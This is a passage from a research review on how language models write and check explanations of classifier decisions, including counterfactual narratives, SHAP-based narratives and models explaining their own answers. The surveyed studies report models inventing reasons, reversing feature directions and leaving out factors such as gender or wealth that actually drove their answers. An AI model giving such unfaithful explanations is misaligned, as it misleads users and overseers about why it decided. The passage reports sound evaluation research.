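Fredes and Vitrià did this for 100 people. With five counterfactuals, 93 per cent of the new records got the higher prediction when the prompt had no worked example, and 79 per cent did when it had one. A third version, which merged three separate explanations, reached 72 per cent. Fredes and Vitrià conclude that larger sets of counterfactuals help. Sets of five did, but sets of three did slightly worse than single counterfactuals, at 84 against 86 per cent without the worked example and 73 against 75 per cent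 with it. Merging explanations raised the average number of rules to 9.61, and the new records followed only 44 per cent of them.

A pass shows that GPT-4o, when given the advice, produced a record that the forest classifies as high-income. It might have managed this without the advice, since it already associates degrees and professional jobs with higher incomes. Asking for a high-income record with no advice, or with advice written for somebody else, would test this, but the published results include no such control. Fredes and Vitrià did check for memorized records, and found that 10 to 27 per cent of the new records already existed in the dataset. They think this could be coincidence, because the features that usually change have few possible values.

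For the 41-year-old man, GPT-4o wrote a record with a bachelor's degree, a professional job and self-employment, and the forest accepted it. The explanation's claim about divorce was wrong, but it still passed because the new record left him married. The record also made three changes at once, so the forest's answer doesn't show which of them he needed. The program scored the record generously, counting it as following four of the five rules. One of these was the rule that hours matter less, which the program considered satisfied because the man works fewer than 40 hours, as he did in the original record.

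### Three drafts merged into one narrative

Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, aimed to produce good narratives with models small enough to run on ordinary hardware. Their system explains one counterfactual at a time. In the version they prefer, a model with half a billion parameters writes three drafts, and a model with 3 billion compares and merges them. Both models were first trained to imitate a "teacher" with 32 billion parameters. The classifier is a decision tree that applies at most four tests to each person. It correctly classifies 84 per cent of people in the Adult data and 82 per cent of passengers in a second dataset, about survival on the Titanic.

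Along with each narrative, the language model fills in a form with the old and new feature values and the old and new predictions. A program compares the form with the real records and computes three scores. Let E be the set of narratives and k the number of features in each form.

Average feature faithfulness = (number of features with both values correct) / (|E| · k)

Perfect feature faithfulness = (number of narratives with every feature correct) / |E|

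Target faithfulness = (number of narratives with both predictions correct) / |E|

Suppose two narratives have three features each, and the only mistake is one wrong value. Average feature faithfulness is 5/6, or 0.83, while perfect feature faithfulness, which is stricter, is 0.5. The table gives perfect feature faithfulness and the target score for the main combinations after training.

| Who writes the narrative | Adult: features | Adult: target | Titanic: features | Titanic: target |
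|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, one narrative | 0.865 | 0.980 | 0.590 | 0.945 |
| Half-billion model, one draft | 0.485 | 0.515 | 0.740 | 0.840 |
| Half-billion drafts, merged by the 3-billion model | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.780 | 0.985 |
| 3-billion model, one draft | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.625 | 0.920 |
| 3-billion drafts, merged by the 3-billion model | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.737 | 0.987 |

The best feature score on the Titanic data, 0.785, came from another drafting model with 1.5 billion parameters. Giorgi and colleagues credit the merging step with much of the improvement. On the Adult data, though, a single draft by the 3-billion model scores slightly higher than the preferred system, so the larger model seems to matter more than the merging. Merging helps that model more on the Titanic data, where its score rises from 0.625 to 0.737. Merging with a weak model can lower the score sharply. When the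 half-billion model merged its own drafts on the Titanic data, the score fell from 0.740 to 0.243.

Fifteen people also rated the narratives from 1 to 5 on five questions about the language, the clarity of the text and whether the changes made sense in context. The preferred system averaged between 4.0 and 4.6 on these questions, about the same as the teacher, while the half-billion-parameter model alone averaged around 3. The questions did not cover whether the narrative was true of the tree, so the ratings measure plausibility.

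Even the automatic scores measure less than their names suggest, because the program checks only the form, not the narrative. Giorgi and colleagues took this method from their earlier work on networks of linked items, *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models* (Giorgi, Campagnano and colleagues, 2024), where the form lists an item's class, features and neighbours. They assume that a model that fills in the form correctly has also understood the changes it writes about. But one of the drafts printed for the Adult data attributes the higher prediction partly to "older age", although the man is 33 in both records. A draft with this error could still get full marks if every value in its form were correct.

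### Claims that the tree could have settled

The form also has no field for how much a feature mattered, although the narratives are full of such claims. The prompt includes an instruction to assess the influence of each changed feature, "leveraging dataset knowledge to justify its impact". The model doesn't receive the tree's questions or any further predictions. The two records show only that all the changes together altered the answer, so anything the model writes about the effect of a single change is a guess.

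In the printed example, a divorced white man of 33 has a blue-collar job. In the counterfactual he is married, his job is white-collar and his race is "Other". According to one draft, being married "often signifies stability" and probably improves his earning potential. The merging model correctly dropped a claim about his age, which had not changed. It ranked occupation as the main factor and marriage second, and suggested that the change of race might have a slight positive effect. To explain that effect, it raised the possibility that "Other" includes groups with higher average incomes. That concerns incomes in the population, whereas the tree may not use race at all.

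Merging the drafts cannot resolve this, since all three come from the same pair of records. When drafts conflict, the merging model's prompt gives preference to statements that fit the dataset description and the list of changes. If all three drafts include the claim that marriage helps, the drafting model may only have made the same guess three times.

The tree contains at most 15 questions, so one can trace the route each record takes and also run the tree on the six smaller combinations of the three changes. If marriage alone raises the prediction above $50,000 and the new job alone does not, the narrative is wrong about the main factor. If marriage and the job raise it only together, ranking one above the other makes little sense. If those two changes are enough without the change of race, race does not belong in the explanation. The paper does not report results for any of these combinations.

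Divorce goes with a higher predicted income in one paper's example, and marriage does in the other's. The two claims need not conflict, because they concern different classifiers and different men, and even one classifier can respond to marriage differently depending on the person's job. One could test the claims by running the forest on the 41-year-old man with only the divorce changed, and the tree on the 33-year-old man with only the marriage changed. Neither paper reports doing so, so both claims remain guesses about a classifier. They are not evidence about whether marriage affects what people earn.

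Giorgi and colleagues warn that narratives could be highly persuasive but subtly inaccurate, and could hide a model's flaws or biases. Still, they call the narratives contextually accurate in their conclusion, and the copied values are not enough to establish this.

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, treat causal wording as a goal. They argue that people understand connected stories with causes and effects better than lists of features, and they propose scores that reward such writing. In their example, a classifier rates an applicant as a good credit risk, and the narrative is based on a list of SHAP numbers. After stating the prediction, the narrative continues "It starts by looking at the requested credit amount" and then brings in the applicant's age as a counterweight. The features and the directions of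 their effects match the numbers. But SHAP numbers contain no information about what a classifier considers first, so the example gets its story-like structure by adding an unsupported claim about the classifier.

### Audits of narratives written from feature attributions

Two other studies from 2026 checked narratives claim by claim, but the language models received feature attributions instead of changed records. Every attribution has a plus or minus sign, which makes claims about direction easy to check.

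Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system that estimates whether borrowers will default, and used a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to explain its estimates. Following the usual precautions, they limited the prompt to the four strongest factors for each applicant, each marked as increasing or decreasing the risk, along with the applicant's details and some general information. They closely audited the narrative for one applicant, who was 34, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The system put the risk of default at 94 per cent.

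The language model wrote that the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and business purpose raised the risk. According to the attributions, only home ownership status raised it and the other three lowered it. Age was not even among the four factors supplied to the language model. The explanation also left out the size of the loan, which had by far the largest attribution and is the obvious reason to worry about a loan equal to a year's income. Pratama and Tseng stress that one case cannot show how often such failures happen. But the case does show that a careful prompt does not guarantee a correct explanation, since the prompt included the correct directions for income and business purpose.

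Pratama and Tseng suggest that what the language model had already learned about credit overrode the attributions in the prompt. This is plausible for the business purpose, because people often think of ventures as risky. It's less convincing for income, since few people would expect $92,000 a year to count against an applicant. The model is also small and may simply have handled the prompt badly. The attributions themselves are uncertain. They are averages of SHAP and LIME, which ranked the features quite differently, and across applicants income had a positive effect nearly as often as a negative one. Even a narrative that matched the attributions could therefore have misdescribed the classifier.

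*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), published in November, audits five language models and provides the error rates. Each model explained 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Some of these decisions were hypothetical uses of a classifier's prediction, such as refusing promotion to employees predicted to leave. Each prompt included the person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values.

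The models copied between 93 and almost 100 per cent of values correctly. They differed much more on whether a feature had counted for or against the person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about this 98.6 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 94.4 per cent and Mistral Large 89.7 per cent. The two small models, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o mini, were right only 76.2 and 71.2 per cent of the time. This is a reason for caution about the scores for the Adult systems, since a test of copied values alone would have made GPT-4o mini look reliable.

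In 86 per cent of the direction errors, the language model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the promotion data, for example, the classifier treated one to five years of work experience as favourable in every case, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 narratives, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment.

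Sometimes the prompt gave no reason for the decision, and the model made one up. For a third of the students, all three listed features had lowered the predicted risk of failing. These students could still be assigned to remedial classes because the study set the threshold at a predicted risk of only 10 per cent. Two of the models produced explanations that implied a fault, such as "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past", for students who had never failed a class. GPT-4o mini also misstated facts, telling employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few.

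These errors are more common for some groups than others. About half of the women in the promotion data had one to five years' experience, compared with a quarter of the men. As a result, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men. There was a similar gap between younger and older employees, and it remained when the researchers told the model that the younger ones were older. The gap therefore came from the work records, not the stated age, so hiding people's age or gender from the language model would not fix it.

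Van den Bulck and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer of these mistakes, and their results support this. But a bank may prefer a small model it can run itself, so that it doesn't have to send customers' data to another company. In this study, the small models invented reasons most freely.

### When the language model knows better than the classifier

A sensible classifier usually agrees with common knowledge, so it is hard to tell which of the two a narrative about it follows. Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, separated them by training a classifier on film reviews with the labels swapped. It usually calls a glowing review negative and a hostile one positive, and it is right about only 17 per cent of normal reviews. They then asked language models to edit reviews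 so that this classifier's answer would change.

The classifier's labels are swapped, so changing its answer on a glowing review from "negative" to "positive" requires making the review hostile. A language model that relies on its own understanding will praise the film even more, and the answer will stay the same. The prompts included a worked example with the swapped labels, so the models could have noticed the swap. The researchers also tried two kinds of help. In one, the prompt listed the words that mattered most to the classifier. In the other, the model wrote five edits, and the researchers ran the classifier on all of them and kept the closest one that changed the answer. The table gives the percentage of reviews for which the answer changed.

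| Language model | Word list, accurate classifier | Word list, swapped labels | Five edits checked, accurate classifier | Five edits checked, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97 | 38 | 99 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 94 | 28 | 99 | 76 |
| Llama 2 | 86 | 16 | 94 | 44 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the language models rely on their own knowledge instead of following the classifier. The size of the drop makes this convincing, although the accurate classifier was also a different, more complex type, which may account for part of the drop. Checking the edits helped most, partly because it gives the language model five attempts. The final edit has usually passed a test on the classifier, but checking doesn't make the language model understand the classifier any better.

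The usual benchmarks can hide this problem. *LIBERTy*, a 2026 benchmark, compares edits with counterfactuals computed from the known process that produced the texts. It attributes language models' good results on older benchmarks to the fact that people wrote the reference edits there and edit in similar ways to language models. On the computed counterfactuals, explanations based on the models' edits failed because the edits followed rough assumptions about which features go together.

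All this concerns editing. In the Adult systems, a search program finds and tests the changes before the language model describes them, so the counterfactuals don't have this problem. The language model's explanations of why each change mattered can still have it, because the language model writes them from the same general knowledge and nobody checks them against the classifier.

### Checking the finished text

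If a prompt cannot guarantee a true narrative, the result needs checking. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) automates this check for narratives based on SHAP. One language model writes the text, and another lists the rank, direction and value that the text states for each feature. An ordinary program compares this list with the SHAP table and reports the errors, and the first model revises the text. The loop repeats until no errors remain or it reaches a set number of rounds.

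He and Martens started with 100 narratives from the worst of four runs, to leave room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all the roles, the number with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after the next. The simplest version, which only told the writer which features had errors, did best. A version in which another model turned the errors into detailed instructions ended with 9 faulty narratives, though they ran each version only once. When they added a model that suggested smoother wording, the features were in the wrong order more often in four of the five datasets, so a polished text needs to be checked again.

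The reading step also makes mistakes. In the experiments by He and Martens, it sometimes reported errors in narratives that had none, and having five models vote on the reading improved the results for four of the five writers. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 readings by hand and found 94 fully correct. When a narrative gives no number, He and Martens count its value as correct, so a writer can avoid an error by changing "four absences" to "some absences". The loop compares the text only with SHAP, assuming that SHAP is faithful to the classifier.

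A narrative about a counterfactual allows a better check, because its claims can be tested on the classifier itself. The table shows such checks for the two printed Adult examples.

| Claim or omission in the text | What to check it against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce raises income with the same occupation | Record 2 | False, the occupation changed |
| A professional job raises income with the same marital status | Record 2 | False, the marital status changed |
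| Older age raised the prediction (one draft) | The man's two records | False, he is 33 in both |
| No mention of gender | Record 4 | A change is missing |
| Marriage raised the prediction | The tree, with only marriage changed | Not tested |
| Working more hours can help | The forest, with longer hours | Not tested |
| Marriage signifies stability | Nothing in the classifier | A claim about the world |

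A program can find the false claims and the missing change by comparing records, without running the classifier again, provided that it works from the sentences in the narrative and not from a form that the language model filled in separately. Some changes are superfluous, so an omission doesn't always need correcting, but somebody should run a test before deciding that.

Claims about a single change require running the classifier with only that change. For record 2, the evidence already supports the sentence "The model would have predicted more than $50,000 if you had been divorced and had a professional job." If the forest makes the same prediction for a married professional, the explanation can omit the divorce. Checking "Working more hours can help" requires several runs, because a classifier may change its prediction at 35 hours but not at 45.

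Running the classifier cannot confirm that marriage is a sign of stability. The narrative should either omit a claim like this or cite separate evidence for it and make clear that it isn't about the classifier. Omitting it will make the text read less like a story, and readers may rate it lower.

Pratama and Tseng recommend falling back on a fixed template when a narrative fails. Their checks require that every factor named was among those supplied, that its direction is right, and that the strongest factor appears. These checks would have stopped their faulty credit narrative. For a counterfactual, the fallback is a sentence that lists only the tested changes.

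Before using a language model to write these narratives, a company could test it with swapped labels, an idea from Nguyen and colleagues. The company would train a classifier on income records with the two classes exchanged, have the language model explain some of the classifier's predictions, and run the same checks. If the narratives still present a degree as the way to a higher predicted income, the language model is describing the job market rather than the classifier.

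## Language models that explain their own classifications

In the Adult systems, a language model described the behaviour of a separate classifier. Language models also classify inputs themselves, and people ask them to explain the results. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is given the details of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 and answers that he is at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have changed the answer to "low risk", and the model replies that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough.

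The reply is only a prediction of how the model would answer a question it hasn't received yet. No search program found this value, and nobody has tried it on the model. The doctor may still take the reply as inside knowledge because it is in the first person. To test such predictions, researchers have the model classify an input, then ask it for a revised input that it would put in the other class. They then have the model classify the revised input in a new conversation that contains neither the first answer nor the request for a revision. The counterfactual is valid if the model now gives the intended answer.

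The last step needs a fresh context because the earlier conversation shows which answer the model is supposed to give. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran this step on seven open models, both in a fresh context and with the earlier conversation in view. When predicting from census descriptions whether people earn more than $50,000, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave the intended answer for 67 per cent of its own revised descriptions in a fresh context, and for 99 per cent with the earlier conversation in view. On school maths problems, Mistral Small's rate rose from 0 to 86 per cent. The earlier conversation can also lower the rate. A smaller Llama model fell from 33 to 9 per cent on yes-or-no decisions about loans, medical treatment and similar matters. Asking a model in the same chat whether its explanation holds is therefore a poor check.

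### Edits that work and edits that are small

A valid counterfactual can still be nearly useless. "You would have been approved if your income had been 500" is true of the three-feature loan model, but it gives the applicant little idea of how close she was to approval. Researchers therefore also test minimality, which here means that the revision changes the input no more than necessary. This is stricter than requiring a minimal change set. Raising income to 500 is a minimal change set because it changes only one feature, but it fails the minimality test because raising income to 50 would have been enough.

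Mayne and colleagues measure how far a revision overshoots:

excess distance = d(original, revision) − d(original, nearest input that gets the other answer)

The distance d is the average change across all features, with each change divided by that feature's full range, so it runs from 0 to 1. Finding the nearest input that changes the model's answer requires knowing its answer to every possible input. Mayne and colleagues made this feasible by using only two to four features and running the model on every combination of their values. In one task, the model predicted from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000 (1,920 combinations). In another, it predicted from floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors whether a house costs more than $1.5 million (1,600 combinations). In the third, it predicted heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol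 (1,936 combinations). The predictions don't need to be right, because the explanations are about the model's answers.

Suppose a model classifies a house with 3,000 square feet, two bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors as priced below $1.5 million. The nearest house it classifies as above that price has 5,000 square feet and is otherwise the same. Areas in the data range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the distance is 2,000/9,500 divided by the number of features, four, or about 0.05. If the model's counterfactual is the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.71 and the excess is 0.65. If the counterfactual changes only the area, to 4,500 square feet, the change is small but the counterfactual is invalid.

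Mayne and colleagues tried two prompts on seven models. In the first, they asked for a revision that would lead to the other answer. In the second, they asked for the smallest such revision, explained the distance formula, and told the model to land just across its own decision boundary. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of valid counterfactuals, with the average excess distance of the valid ones in brackets.

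| Model | Income, any edit | Income, smallest | Houses, any edit | Houses, smallest | Heart, any edit | Heart, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 (0.15) | 50 (0.02) | 100 (0.32) | 15 (0.01) | 100 (0.19) | 32 (0.01) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 (0.14) | 15 (0.03) | 100 (0.41) | 10 (0.01) | 100 (0.30) | 25 (0.01) |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89 (0.11) | 11 (0.01) | 92 (0.35) | 13 (0.01) | 94 (0.41) | 34 (0.02) |
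| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93 (0.06) | 10 (0.01) | 78 (0.30) | 21 (0.03) | 91 (0.30) | 25 (0.01) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 (0.11) | 67 (0.02) | 100 (0.37) | 18 (0.07) | 100 (0.47) | 23 (0.07) |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 (0.15) | 52 (0.03) | 100 (0.38) | 19 (0.05) | 100 (0.34) | 19 (0.01) |
| o3 | 100 (0.16) | 50 (0.02) | 100 (0.42) | 40 (0.01) | 100 (0.50) | 32 (0.02) |

With the first prompt, nearly every revision worked, but many changed much more than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to revise a house's details to put it above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the data in 46 per cent of cases. With the second prompt, most revisions failed. Average validity on the income task fell from 97 to 36 per cent. The valid revisions were close to the nearest possible one, but this is partly because a small edit only works on an input that was near the boundary. Across all models and tasks, the revision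 was the smallest possible in 2.9 per cent of cases with the first prompt and 14.9 per cent with the second.

An explanation that overshoots is true but uninformative, while an invalid one is false. For example, a doctor who is wrongly told that a blood pressure of 130 would have changed the model's "high risk" classification will have a wrong idea of how the model works.

The trade-off persisted when Mayne and colleagues tried twenty rewordings of each prompt and three other distance formulas on Llama 3.3 70B. (They report testing the formulas on the house data, but the numbers match the income results.) On the income task, 91.4 per cent of Llama's invalid revisions stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the original question, so an unstable decision boundary is not the main cause. Difficulty with arithmetic may limit some models, but o3 and the two DeepSeek models, which write out their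 reasoning before answering, picked the nearest of four houses at least 98 per cent of the time.

The more likely cause is that the models don't predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B. The model compared distances correctly, but it often referred to the boundary of some external model and never checked whether its own answer would change. A six-step plan that made it check this raised validity on the house task only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. They point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation.

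They leave open whether this is a fundamental limit. In practice, a model that could send questions to a fresh copy of itself would not need this self-knowledge. It could try several blood pressures and report the highest one that gives "low risk", as a search program does for any other classifier.

### Larger models and newer models

More capable models did not clearly do better in the tests by Mayne and colleagues. When asked for the smallest revision, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity on income, o3 on houses, and the smaller DeepSeek model on heart disease. In the main table of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, larger models mostly did better, although they write that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often. The table covers a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on six tasks. In a fresh context, the larger model did better in 12 of the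 18 comparisons and worse in five. For Llama, validity on film reviews rose from 42 per cent with 8 billion parameters to 94 per cent with 70 billion.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, provide clearer evidence that model size matters. They tested ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on classifying film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The smallest Llama model changed its own answer for 4 per cent of the reviews and the largest for 89 per cent. For Qwen, the rates were 12 and 87 per cent. The rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. On the sentence task, the smallest Qwen model changed its answer 51 per cent of the time, but with two possible answers, a model that answered arbitrarily would also switch about half the time.

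The study, which appeared in September 2026, used the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families from 2024, so it shows the effect of size but not whether newer models do better. It also doesn't show that large models avoid the trade-off. Kalyvas and colleagues measure minimality by how similar the revised text is to the original, since nobody can check every possible text for a smaller edit that works. A revision can score well on similarity and still change more than necessary.

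One of their sample prompts illustrates that a counterfactual can be true of the model even when the answer it explains is wrong. The model wrongly classifies the sentence "An animal is running outside" as supporting the claim that a dog is chasing a ball across a field. It then changes "animal" to "cat" and classifies the edited sentence as not supporting the claim.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that asks the model to first list the words that caused its answer and then change only those. The edits became smaller and closer to the words that people had marked as evidence. Compared with the plain prompt, validity rose in 11 of 20 settings and fell in nine, so the results are more mixed than the paper's statement that faithfulness fell. Validity fell on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models, and for the largest it dropped from 94 to 83 per cent on film reviews. In these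 cases, changing only the listed words worked less often than letting the model edit freely.

### What affects the answer and what the explanation mentions

Most plain-language explanations give reasons instead of proposing an edit to the input. Researchers can test those reasons by editing the input themselves. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 runs. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70 per cent of runs. Its explanations often cited skills, traits and age, but never gender.

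To do this systematically, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answered each version 50 times. The effect of a concept C on the answers to a question x is

effect(x, C) = average over new values c′ of D( P(answer | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

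D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is 0 when they are identical. If an edit moves a model from an even split between two answers to choosing one of them 90 per cent of the time, D is 0.37. The second quantity is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two quantities across the concepts in a question. It is close to 1 if the model mostly mentions the concepts that matter, and negative if it mostly mentions those that don't.

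In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to decide which of them is generally incompetent, or answer "undetermined".

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect, mentions | GPT-4o: effect, mentions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect, mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
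| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o always mentioned what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answer, and never mentioned their wealth, which affected it a lot. The plain correlation between how much each factor affected the answer and how often GPT-4o mentioned it is −0.5. The published score is less negative because Matton and colleagues estimate all the questions together, which pulls unusual scores towards the rest.

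With the original question, GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that both actions were open to interpretation. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, it often chose the man asking for help, although his action was as ambiguous as before. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid judgments about social groups. This is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the mention of wealth made a difference. GPT-3.5, by contrast, was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when he was the rich one, and its explanations did not mention the influence of wealth either.

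Claude's score of 0.45 shows a weakness of the measure. None of the three concepts had a noticeable effect on its answer, so the correlation depends on tiny differences between them, and the plausible range for the score is −0.18 to 1. The effect and mentions of each concept are more informative than the score. They are also more informative than the averages over 30 such questions, which were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The ranges for these averages overlap widely, so they are only weak evidence that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, is the most faithful. The averages also don't show which influences a model hides, and hiding a social bias may be worse than hiding a safety rule.

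Explanations also left out important factors on medical exam questions. In one question, a 19-year-old collapses at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight and refuses food. Claude's explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07 on its answer, but never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect, at 0.32.

Readers will probably take the list of reasons as complete, as with the loan letter that named only income, even though an explanation can leave a concept out without denying that it mattered.

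### Supplying the fact that the model called missing

Some explanations name a missing feature, as the bird sentences did with black wings. When the input is text, a researcher can add that feature. Rastogi (2026) did this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using quiz questions whose candidates are possible answers, such as films or people, each with a short profile. The model chooses one candidate, then names another it ruled out and what is missing from that candidate's profile.

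One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and explained that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying the director died in 2010. The sentence was made up from another film's profile, but it only had to supply the kind of fact the model had called missing. In a fresh prompt, the model chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its first choice. The stated reason therefore affected the choice here, although *The Hole in the Wall* wasn't one of the two films in the question.

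Over many questions, the results are mixed. With three models and four options, the model switched to the rejected candidate after the relevant sentence but not after the irrelevant one in 25 of about 380 cases, and did the reverse in seven. This difference is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The counts were 32 and 15 for the same models with six options, and 10 and 6 for three other models, but neither difference remained significant after the correction.

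The strongest result was unrelated to the stated reason. In 36 cases with six options, the model switched to the candidate it had ruled out when an irrelevant sentence was added to that candidate's profile, but did not switch to a candidate it had never mentioned when the same sentence was added there. The reverse happened in nine cases. The candidate that a model names as rejected is usually its second choice, so almost any change to that profile may be enough to change a close decision. A test without the irrelevant sentence would have counted some of these switches as evidence for the stated reason.

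If the model doesn't switch, its reason may still be partly true, because the rejected candidate may have had other faults. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether the missing fact was the deciding reason than of whether it played any part. Rastogi also warns that the relevant and irrelevant sentences differed in fluency, and the main result was weaker when he took this into account. A simpler check, which doesn't require running the model again, found that in about 32 per cent of the specific rejections the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

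### Predicting a model from its explanation

An explanation that fails these tests may still give people a better idea of how a model behaves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The tasks included predicting heart disease, whether an employee will leave, and income from 1994 census records. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar case. It predicts how the first model will answer the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. In most tasks, the similar case is a real record that differs in one or two features. The score, averaged over five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

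normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent, which is 9.55 of the 27.5 points they could have gained, or 34.7 per cent. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The average share was lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6.0 per cent, and highest on diabetes, at 42.8 per cent.

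The benefit might come from any sensible explanation, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, for example a Claude 4.5 model in place of a GPT-5 model. In every family, the model's own explanations helped more. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the borrowed ones. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The evidence for this advantage is good, but the advantage is small, since the GPT-5 models' borrowed explanations gave almost nine-tenths of the benefit and were based only on the question and the answer.

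In cases where the answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly predicted a different one 17 to 39 per cent of the time without explanations, and 12 to 20 per cent of the time with them. Some of the gain may therefore come from explanations that make the first answer look well founded, so that the predictor gives the same answer for a similar case. The predictors were themselves language models, and the two strongest gained only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Measuring how much people gain would take a separate experiment.

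These results are compatible with the poor counterfactuals in the 2025 study by Mayne, Kearns and colleagues. A model could correctly report that blood pressure matters and that a higher value is worse, which often helps in predicting its answer to a similar case. It could still be wrong about exactly where the boundary is, and therefore about the smallest change that would alter its answer.

### Self-written reasons compared with measured ones

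Instead of asking a model for its reasons, researchers can measure which parts of the input affected its answer and put the result into words. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared these approaches on reading questions. A program altered parts of a passage to find the sentences or words that most affected a model's answer, then filled in a template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The model also wrote its own explanations, either by reasoning step by step before it answered or by justifying the answer afterwards. GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the percentage-point improvement in exactly correct predictions.

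| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Template with the top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with the top sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written afterwards | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Measured evidence rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Template with the top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

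A plain template that quoted the right sentence was much more useful than a justification written afterwards, which is what most users get when they ask a model to explain an answer. Rewriting the measured evidence as a fluent sentence removed most of its value. These results support using templates rather than narratives, at least for prediction.

Step-by-step reasoning improved predictions most, but much of the gain probably came from helping the predictor understand the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. In one example, the reasoning pointed out, as any careful reader could have, that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The predictor then correctly expected the model to give no answer when asked when the Eastern office was founded.

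Mayne, Kang and colleagues found the opposite order for the Qwen 3 models, where explanations addressed to the user helped more than the raw reasoning. The reasoning was over five times as long as the explanations, which may have made the relevant parts hard to find. The tasks also differ. A short statement of what mattered is more useful when the new case is a patient with one or two changed features than when it is a different question about the same passage.

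### How a false explanation can improve predictions

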